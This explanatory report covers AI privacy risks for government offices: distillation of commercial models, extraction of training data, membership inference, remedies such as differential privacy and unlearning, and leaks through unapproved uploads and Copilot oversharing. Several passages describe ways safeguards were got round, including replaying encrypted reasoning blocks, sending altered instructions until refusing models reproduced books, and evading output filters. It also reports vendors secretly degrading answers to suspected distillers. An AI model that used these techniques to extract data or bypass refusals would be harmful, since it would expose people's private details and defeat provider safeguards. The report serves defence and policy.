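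| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime, without a count, of training on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors.

The US government made similar accusations that month. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

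### How strong the accusations are

All of these accounts come from the accusers. The evidence is mostly in private logs that outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' records, so their advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

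The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. Some of the material may have gone into later versions of V3, but the list cannot be right as it stands.

In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The accused companies do not appear to have publicly responded to Anthropic's counts.

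Other critics accept that distillation happens but question whether it is theft. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint as part of an argument over where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic and the agencies both describe distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the fake accounts, the broken terms of service and the scale. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the analyst Qian as saying that such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

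Chinese developers probably used American models heavily through accounts they were not supposed to have. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Anthropic's account is detailed enough that publishing it would be risky if it were false. It is much harder to establish that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, because that depends on what went into each model's training and how well the model would have done without distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

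### The new defences

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The developer's software sends the encrypted block back with the next message so the model can continue from that reasoning. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the blocks, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every API account using its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic has also begun to summarise Claude's reasoning, improved its detection of suspicious requests and required some customers to prove their identity.

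In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The range appears to refer to reasoning, since Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was 10 to 100 times lower than before. A distiller could still collect ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detects, so it could not tell a distiller that had learned to hide better from one that had stopped.

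Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even a real 90% cut from that peak would leave nearly 300,000 a day, about twice DeepSeek's total in the February account. Anthropic says distillation gave significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

The defences also cause some inconvenience for legitimate customers. If an agency built a casework assistant that shortened long conversations by replacing earlier messages with a summary, the check would reject its requests until the developers changed the software or agreed to drop the old reasoning. Dropping it can make the model write more, which costs more. The rule covers Amazon's Bedrock service, so the House's planned prototypes could have the same problem if they use an affected Claude model. Staff who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything.

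### What an office stands to lose

Model extraction poses little danger to a government office that rents a general model, because copying the model takes almost nothing from the office. As long as the vendor keeps its promise not to train on customers' data, even a perfect copy would contain none of the office's mail. The vendor loses some of the value of its investment, and the office goes on working as before.

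Anthropic argues that distillation also poses a wider danger, because a distilled model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. The company says that Zhipu set out to copy American models' hacking abilities. Better hacking tools would threaten every organisation, including government offices, whether or not it used an AI assistant.

When a model has been fine-tuned on an office's records, its answers reflect how the office handles cases, and it may have memorised parts of constituents' letters. An attacker who copies the model's abilities could also obtain some of this information. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack by Chen and colleagues that extracted information about users while copying services built with BERT, an older language model. The attacker still has to be able to question the model. A login limits access to staff and anyone who has stolen a staff account, while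 anyone can question a public chatbot.

An attacker could also use a copy to rehearse. Someone planning to trick an assistant could try thousands of messages on the copy, where the vendor would not see the failures, and send only the one that worked. Some evidence suggests this could succeed. Zhao and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, who found that a copied model had similar weaknesses to the original when given deliberately misleading inputs. But an attacker who wants to practise on Copilot can buy a licence and test the real product on a mailbox of invented letters. This would be more realistic than using a distilled copy, which would lack Microsoft's retrieval and safety checks. Rehearsal on a copy therefore matters mainly for a custom model that outsiders can question but cannot buy, or for an attacker determined to avoid the vendor's monitoring.

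The most serious risk for an office comes from staff who use a model through a reseller's proxy service. Anthropic says these services often save users' conversations without telling them, and some sell them to AI developers as training data. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations with American models. A caseworker who pasted a constituent's letter into such a service would be giving it to the reseller and possibly to the reseller's customers.

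Anthropic's September account includes similar leaks of government data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek silently passed some of its users' requests to Claude and trained on the answers. One of those users was an IT operator working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a government database. Another was a group building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. Both had chosen DeepSeek, but their data also went to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic says that Xiaomi, too, replayed its customers' conversations through Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Many of those customers had come through routing services, which give users access to many developers' models with one account and are common in the United States and Europe.

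None of Anthropic's government examples involves a legislature, and House and Senate staff with approved tools have no need for a reseller. Data is more likely to reach a reseller through an aide who builds a private tool, looks for a cheap or free model through a routing service and tests it on real letters. A dishonest reseller of any online service could keep its customers' data, so this kind of theft by a supplier is not specific to AI. Distillation makes it more likely because the saved conversations can be sold as training data for other models.

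### When a vendor suspects the wrong customer

The September advisory recommends that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Altering responses could harm a government office if the vendor mistakes the office for a distiller.

The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, heavy use relative to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. In February, Anthropic described another sign, highly repetitive prompts concentrated on a narrow task. A state benefits agency that opened several new accounts and spent the first week sorting a backlog of 40,000 letters with the same instructions would match most of these signs. Its letters would be much less useful for training than hard programming problems,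 and a well-designed detector would take that into account.

Even a good detector can flag many honest customers when distillers are rare. Suppose that a vendor has a million business accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A detector that caught 90% of the distillers and wrongly flagged one honest account in 200 would flag about 4,500 distillers and nearly 5,000 honest customers. (These numbers are invented, and vendors don't publish the real ones.)

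Research suggests that altering a model's answers to hinder copying would also harm honest customers, even if they didn't notice. Libon and colleagues examined antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards words likely to make a copy worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's by about 20%. A distiller could also undo part of the damage to the copy by deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training on them. *DistillGuard* tests nine defences that change a model's output and finds that most give limited protection even against the simplest attacker. Altering an office's answers by mistake could therefore make them worse without doing much to stop real distillers.

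Casework differs from mathematics problems, and a vendor might find a method that affects answers less. For example, summarising the reasoning need not change the final answer. But vendors have already made changes that customers can't see. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a defence that silently added fake tool definitions to the system prompt.

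Altered answers are a particular problem for a government office because the vendor alters them secretly. Staff know something is wrong when the vendor blocks an account or asks for proof of identity, and they can call the vendor or do the work by hand. But if the vendor makes the answers slightly worse, a caseworker may give a constituent the wrong appeal deadline, put it down to an ordinary mistake by the model, and never think to ask the vendor about it.

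A large customer such as the House is probably safe from a false alarm because its vendors know who it is. A small county office is more exposed if its staff share a few ordinary subscriptions, since the agencies say that Chinese developers also share subscriptions among their teams. Giving each staff member a named account under a government contract would make a false alarm less likely.

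## Recovering training data from a model

A model trained on constituents' letters might give a stranger somebody's phone number or medical history. For this to happen, the letter has to be in the training data, the model has to have memorised the relevant words, and the stranger has to find a prompt that makes the model output them. Of these conditions, an office has the most control over whether its letters get into the training data.

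### Telling memory from a good guess

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the probability that the model will write the whole passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training passage as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than general skill at predicting text can explain. Training-data extraction gets the model to write that passage, while membership inference only tests whether the passage was in the training data.

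The usual test for extraction gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it writes the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

A model can also produce a correct answer by guessing. If an agency's addresses all have the form firstname.lastname, for example, a model can produce an employee's email address without ever having seen it. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the same test on similar text that the model could not have trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from later entries. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. The false-positive rate, estimated from the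 later passages, was 1.84%, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent successes. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

This matters for constituent information because a name or an email address is usually much shorter than 50 tokens. A common surname is easier to guess than a random phone number, so a test that counts correct surnames without comparing the count to what guessing would produce will overstate the leak.

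### Why some text sticks

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts its training text a little better. Most of the improvement comes from patterns that many documents share, such as grammar. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing something specific to it. This is probably why *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare sequences, along with repeated ones, among those that models memorise most. A single appearance of a sequence changes the parameters very slightly, and later training may undo the change, but each repetition pushes them in the same direction again.

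In November, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects what a model reproduces, in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small open models, between 1 and 50 times each. They then gave each model the text before each planted detail and checked whether it reproduced the detail. In a test that used the same 50 details throughout, Gemma 2 2B reproduced none after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Gemma 3 1B, tested on a larger set, stayed near zero up to ten appearances and reached 61.7% only at fifty. An office therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another.

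Larger models have more room to store such details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, repeated 2.7% of them exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, repeated 13.6%.

A longer prompt helps recover training data because it narrows down which passage the model is continuing. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), GPT Neo 1.3B output 96 email addresses after prompts of 50 tokens and nearly twice as many after prompts of 200. But the gain depends on the model and the data, and in some other experiments it levelled off at around 50 tokens.

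All of these tests assume that the attacker has the exact words before the secret. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) separates this from two harder tasks: recovering a detail from the person's name alone, and recovering one with a generic request, such as one for phone numbers. A stranger who wants a particular constituent's details will often have only the name. When *Private Memorization Editing* tested name-only prompts, the most successful attack recovered 68 email addresses, which the paper calls relatively small.

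### How many attempts it takes

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a record that doesn't appear in one answer may appear in another. If one attempt reproduces the record with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent chance $p = 0.001$ of success, 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.999^{693} \approx 0.5$). A 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts, which a simple program could make in a day unless the provider limited or noticed them.

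The attacker also has to recognise the right answer. Among 693 answers, the real phone number may appear once and invented numbers hundreds of times. The real number would stand out if it appeared more often than any single invented one. Otherwise, the attacker would have to call the numbers to check them.

Some memorised text cannot be extracted in practice. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, using a later book by the same author as the comparison. By their test, the model had memorised 68.5% of the text, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. The least likely memorised passages had probabilities around $10^{-21}$. An attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of extracting one of these passages.

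### Books from production models

In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Chatbots are harder to attack this way because developers train them to answer requests, and often to refuse requests for training data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got around that training in ChatGPT with prompts that asked it to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually produced unrelated text from its training data. The team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of text likely to have been in the training data.

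Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They counted only nearly exact passages of 100 words or more. These are the best single runs for the first Harry Potter book:

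| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised. Unlike a letter about a late pension payment, a bestseller also appears online in many copies and quotations.

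Fine-tuning can make a chatbot reproduce text that it normally withholds. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, using only Haruki Murakami's novels. They then gave the models summaries of books by other authors. On average, the models' answers covered 48.5% of the words in a book, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o before the fine-tuning. About three-quarters of that coverage came from matches of only five to nine words, so the average is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. However, some matches ran to more than 460 words, which is too long to be a coincidence. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real prose restores the model's access to text it had already stored. They cite two other studies that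 found a similar effect with personal details.

An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model on its correspondence might expose both those letters and personal details from the developer's training data.

All of these commercial models date from 2025 or earlier. There seem to be no comparable published tests of the models that government offices use now. Newer models may have better safeguards, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they have stopped memorising training data.

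### Personal details

In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested whether a model would reproduce personal details from its original training data. He took 500 training documents, each containing a real email address or phone number, and gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, allowing 32 attempts per document. He counted a leak only if the model produced the right detail there and did not produce it after unrelated text, which ruled out details that the model would write anywhere. By this measure, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 35.8% for code and configuration files and 12.1% for ordinary prose, which is closer to a constituent's letter.

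*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the data closest to casework in this research, 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital. The researchers fine-tuned models on these letters to write follow-up plans. The letters contained patients' and doctors' names, but the researchers masked the names in the plans that the models learned to write. They then prompted each model with 50 tokens from a letter to see whether it would output the next name.

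The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name once, and so did the same model before fine-tuning, which had presumably never seen the letters. When the researchers also supplied the name's initial, the fine-tuned model was right 91 times and the original 25 times, but each model's correct answers covered only 15 different names. Of all the personal details, which were mostly dates, the fine-tuned model reproduced about 0.6% and the original 0.9%.

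Szep and colleagues stress that the risk persists, and they show that fine-tuning made the model more confident about the true names. But their comparison with the original model suggests that many of the matches were guesses. They also found that the number of times a detail appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it, whereas repetition had a very strong effect in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

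The difference may come from what the models learned to write. Noor and colleagues trained theirs to output email addresses and phone numbers, while the hospital models learned to write plans with the names masked. A model that drafts replies to constituents would resemble the hospital models in reading long, messy letters. But if it were trained on the office's real replies, with names, addresses and case numbers left in, it would learn to write personal details, which is closer to Noor and colleagues' more dangerous experiment.

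### The limits of membership inference

Researchers usually score a membership inference attack by how often it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. The attack scored below 0.7 in practical settings, even though it requires training many similar models for comparison, which most outsiders could not afford.

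Higher scores can be misleading. On a popular benchmark, Maricato scored 0.97 with a program that never consulted the model. The training records described earlier events than the other records, so the program could identify them by their wording alone. On a fairer benchmark, he measured no improvement from using the model.

A model fine-tuned on a small, sensitive collection is more exposed. Membership inference scored above 0.96 in some of Noor and colleagues' training set-ups, but only 0.51 to 0.74 in their main comparison on the models trained without privacy protection. The likely attacker is someone who already suspects the answer, such as an employer who has a draft of a complaint and wants to know whether a whistleblower office received it.

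A model can be vulnerable to extraction even when membership inference performs poorly on it. Maricato's 83 leaks came from the same family of models on which membership inference had failed, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a low risk of one does not ensure a low risk of the other. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, a membership score that could often identify training records was barely better than chance (0.54) at predicting which of them would be extracted. An office that commissions a privacy test of a fine-tuned model should therefore ask the testers to attempt extraction directly and to run the same prompts on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

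### Four ways a constituent's details might get in

Imagine that a constituent, Maria Keller, writes to her representative about a disability claim and includes her phone number and diagnosis.

If a caseworker types a letter into a service that does not train on customer data, the letter does not affect the model's parameters. An attacker could extract it from the model only if the provider broke its terms or trained on the letter by mistake. Stealing it from the context window or the logs would be a different attack.

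The caseworker might instead use a personal consumer account whose provider does train on conversations. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes data uploaded by users as part of what developers train on. For a stranger to recover Keller's number, the provider would have to select that conversation for training and fail to remove the number. The model would then have to memorise it, probably from a single appearance in an enormous amount of text. The stranger would also have to write a prompt specific enough to lead to her, get past the model's refusals, and tell her real number from an invented one. A model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data, so recovery is possible, but the chance is very small for any one letter. It grows if the caseworker pastes in the whole email thread again with every new message.

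Fine-tuning a model on ten years of casework removes several of these obstacles. Keller's letters are certain to be in the training data, and the dataset is small enough that her details make up a noticeable part of it. Her details are also likely to be repeated, because a claim that lasts two years can produce dozens of emails, most of them quoting the earlier ones, with her phone number in every signature. Two of the four models in Noor and colleagues' study reproduced more than 60% of details that appeared ten times.

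The stranger would still need access to the model, through a public chatbot or a stolen staff login. A suitable prompt would be easier to write than in the other cases because anyone who has received a letter from the office knows its standard phrases, although those phrases appear in letters to thousands of constituents and wouldn't single out Keller. A former husband who knows the nature of her claim, the month she applied and the name of her caseworker could write a much more specific prompt. Whether it would work depends on the model, and the hospital experiment suggests that it often wouldn't. Keller would have no way of knowing that the office was taking this risk with information people had given it in confidence.

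A developer might also have obtained her details without the office's involvement, from public records or a stolen database posted online. The stranger could then extract them only if the model had memorised them from the web and would output them when asked. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including judges and politicians. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Some of these precise or consistent answers could still be wrong, and an ordinary constituent appears online far less often than a celebrity. If the details are still online, they are easier to find with a search engine. Extraction adds most to the danger when someone has had an address taken down, perhaps after a threat, and a model trained before the removal still contains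 it. The legislator is probably at greater risk of this than the constituent.

### Remedies and what they cost

Removing duplicates before training takes little effort, and the evidence on repetition suggests it should help, but the results are mixed. Maricato found no measurable reduction in leaks from models trained on a deduplicated collection, possibly because removing copies of a document leaves an email address that appears in many different documents. An office would have to strip quoted messages and signatures from its email threads as well as delete identical letters.

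Stripping personal details goes further. Software replaces names, addresses, identity numbers and similar details with placeholders. It works best on details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. Names are harder to find, and Szep and colleagues needed fixed rules, a language model and a manual check to find them all. Even with the names removed, a letter can identify its author if it says the writer is the only midwife on a small island. Removing such facts protects the author but also removes some of what the model was supposed to learn.

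Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, let $A$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. When both are zero, the record makes no difference, and larger values of $\varepsilon$ allow it more influence. Suppose a stranger would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting Keller's number from a model that had never seen her letter. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, training on the letter could raise that chance to at most about 158 in a million, because $e^5$ is about 148 and $\delta$ adds another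 10.

The training program caps how far each example can move the parameters and then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues used these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and recovered none of the planted details in 9,600 tests, even details that appeared 50 times. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. It covers one appearance of a record, and for 50 copies the effective $\varepsilon$ is 250, which is too high to guarantee useful protection. The result therefore depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

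Szep and colleagues describe a related gap in differential privacy. It protects the records a person contributed, but the same person may also appear in other people's records. Keller's sister, her doctor and the benefits agency might all have written to the office about her.

The noise also makes the model worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Noor and colleagues' Llama model fell from 79% correct to 47%, and Gemma 2 from 87% to 74%. VaultGemma fell to 32%, about the score expected from guessing among three answers. The hospital models lost much less, about two points on a different measure, after the researchers adjusted the training to suit the method. But training was unstable, and differential privacy did not reduce the number of names that came out directly from the largest model they tried it on, which had 8 billion parameters.

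An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It requires few resources and no change to the model. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), describing earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues, notes that a filter that blocks exact copies of training text can still let the information through if the user asks for a slightly different style. Ahmed and colleagues also got past filters by asking for the book in short pieces. A filter that blocked everything resembling a phone number would be harder to evade, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a constituent which number to ring.

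The simplest remedy is to keep the records in a searchable store and let the assistant retrieve them. The office can then check each user's permissions, correct mistakes and delete letters, which it can't do reliably once the records have been trained into a model's parameters. To teach the assistant the office's style, staff can put a few invented or carefully cleaned letters in the context window. Retrieval makes each request longer and depends on good search. It also puts whole letters in front of the model, where an attacker could use a malicious message to try to make the assistant disclose them. Retrieval is still the better choice for most offices, because casework requires the current facts of a case and a fine-tuned model can only recall old ones imprecisely.

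### Deleting one person

If Keller asks the office to erase her records, it can delete her emails and files. But a model trained on them has no separate entry for her to delete, because training spread their influence across many parameters that also hold what the model learned from everyone else.

The sure method is to retrain the model without her letters, but retraining a large general model for each request is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore tried "unlearning", further training intended to remove specific information from a model. Ha and colleagues report that these methods often suppress the information without removing it. Rephrased questions or a little further training on related text can bring it back. Unlearning can also damage unrelated knowledge.

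Whiteout, a tool for protecting personal details, trains the model on about ten examples that give the person a false birthday or address. In its creators' tests on seven models, this reliably stopped the models from revealing the real detail. However, the model's developer would be deliberately teaching it something untrue about a named person, and would have to know the real detail and verify who was asking.

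Checking that a deletion worked is also difficult. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers built models that never revealed a secret when prompted with the text that preceded it in training, but revealed it 98 to 100% of the time in response to a different prompt. The researchers planted the secrets, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But a test using only Keller's own sentences could pass a model that still contains her number.

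An office that has fine-tuned its own model can remove one person's data more easily than a large developer can. Fine-tuning often trains only a small set of added parameters, which the office can discard while keeping the general model. Szep and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took at most 24 hours on a single processor, so retraining without one person's letters is practical for a model of that size. The office would first have to find every letter that mentions her, including those from her sister.

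## Leaks in ordinary use

Constituent information can leak without anyone attacking the model. Staff sometimes share the information with a service their office hasn't approved. An assistant may show it to a colleague whose permissions are too broad, or a control meant to block the assistant's access to it may fail. An unapproved upload in Australia is probably the best-documented case so far of a government losing the public's information through a chatbot.

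### The New South Wales spreadsheet

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a New South Wales state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the details of people who had applied to the Resilient Homes Program. Through this program, the state government offered to buy, raise or help rebuild flood-prone homes in the Northern Rivers region after severe floods in 2022. According to the agency's *Public Notification Register*, the spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with names, addresses, dates of birth and "sensitive personal information".

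An executive of the authority gave a fuller account at a state budget hearing in February 2026, which Butcher (2026) reported in *New details emerge on RA data breach*. The contractor had downloaded the file from Salesforce, the software that held the programme's records, and put it into a personal ChatGPT account, which broke state IT policy. The authority's monitoring systems detected the file, but the contractor at first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several times for the right ones.

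The minister responsible, Janelle Saffin, told the hearing that she was formally notified on 7 July, nearly four months after the upload. The public found out on 6 October, when Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025) announced an expert review. The NSW Reconstruction Authority estimated in its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that the breach affected up to 3,000 people. By 14 October it had checked the rows and put the number at 2,031, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025). For almost seven months, those people did not know to be especially wary of callers who knew about their flood claims.

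Nobody has publicly shown that the information went further than OpenAI. On its current page about the case, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority reports no evidence that a third party has seen the data or that it is available online, and rates the risk of misuse as low. The file contained no passport, tax, Medicare or driver's licence numbers, which supports that rating.

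The authority has been searching the internet and the dark web for copies, but such a search finds only what somebody has posted. It would not reveal a thief who logged in to the contractor's account and read the file there. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* similarly described how hard it is to monitor access to a public AI tool. In a register entry published a year after the upload, the authority still described the exposure as "ongoing", so it apparently could not confirm that every copy was gone. If OpenAI trained a model on the file, some of it could in principle resurface, though this is unlikely for any one person's details.

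The independent review found weaknesses in the authority's governance, training and data security. The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems. The limit on downloads is probably more useful, because staff can't upload a spreadsheet they couldn't export. An upload block has to recognise both the tool and the data, and it normally works only on the authority's own computers and network.

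Uploads like this are probably common, but the figures are poor. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that almost a third of workers secretly use AI at work. The figure appears to come from Netskope, which sells software for controlling such use.

### The acting head of CISA

The closest American case involves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal civilian networks. In January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* summarises the accounts of four officials, who said the uploads set off security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland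 Security. The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT* reports that most of the department's employees could not use ChatGPT and that Gottumukkala had asked for special access.

This case is much less certain than the Australian one. The account of the uploads comes from unnamed officials, while CISA reportedly said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and that the use was "short-term and limited". On 5 February, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask whether the reports were accurate, what the permission covered, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents (Grassley, 2026). The files also seem to have been about contracts, not members of the public.

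In both cases, monitoring apparently detected the upload but did not prevent it. Gottumukkala's case also shows why exceptions are difficult to make. If a senior official can use a tool that most staff can't, somebody has to specify which documents the exception covers, and the official has to remember those limits while working.

### Files that were open all along

A connected assistant can cause a leak even when staff use only approved tools. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches with its user's permissions, including any granted by mistake. Microsoft calls this problem "oversharing" and lists it among the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

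Ordinary mistakes with permissions can expose files to too many people. Someone might set a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, to "public", which opens it to the whole organisation, or add a group called "everyone except external users" to a folder that only five people need. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) also lists default sharing settings that include everyone, and files whose permissions no longer match their site's. According to Microsoft, a link open to everyone in the organisation gives a person access only once they click it, but pasting it into an email gives all the recipients access immediately.

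Such mistakes often did little harm when finding a file meant knowing where it was or guessing the words in it. Copilot can also search by meaning. According to Microsoft, its index represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A common way to compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ is by the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

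Suppose the index described each text with just two numbers, one for how much it concerns money and one for how much it concerns travel. (Real vectors are far longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.) A question about families in financial trouble might be $(3,1)$, a letter from a man who has skipped meals since his benefit stopped $(6,3)$, and a train timetable $(1,5)$. The letter's cosine similarity to the question is 0.99 and the timetable's is 0.50, so the search returns the letter, even if it contains neither "financial" nor "trouble".

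With the index, a file that nobody would have looked for can now turn up in answer to a question about something else, although the index does not change who can open it. Administrators can exclude particular sites from the index but can't switch it off. Microsoft's list of supported content includes a user's own mailbox but not shared mailboxes. A constituent's letter is therefore easier to find this way if someone has saved it to a SharePoint folder that too many people can open than if it is still in a shared casework inbox.

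In a Microsoft demonstration of the problem, a fictional salesperson named Adele asks Copilot about product plans for 2025 and gets several confidential documents, with working links to them. The answer also mentions Project Thunderbolt, which she hadn't heard of. She clicks on a follow-up question that Copilot suggests and gets the project's specifications and prices. With an ordinary search box, she would have had to know the project's name or guess some words from its files.

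Real cases are harder to document. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a December report in Fortune, starts from a comedy sketch in which Copilot tells an employee that she is about to lose her job. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told Fortune that his company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury argues that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, but an agent keeps searching after it hits dead ends. His explanation of the mechanism seems right, but his account is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen, because he gives no count and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

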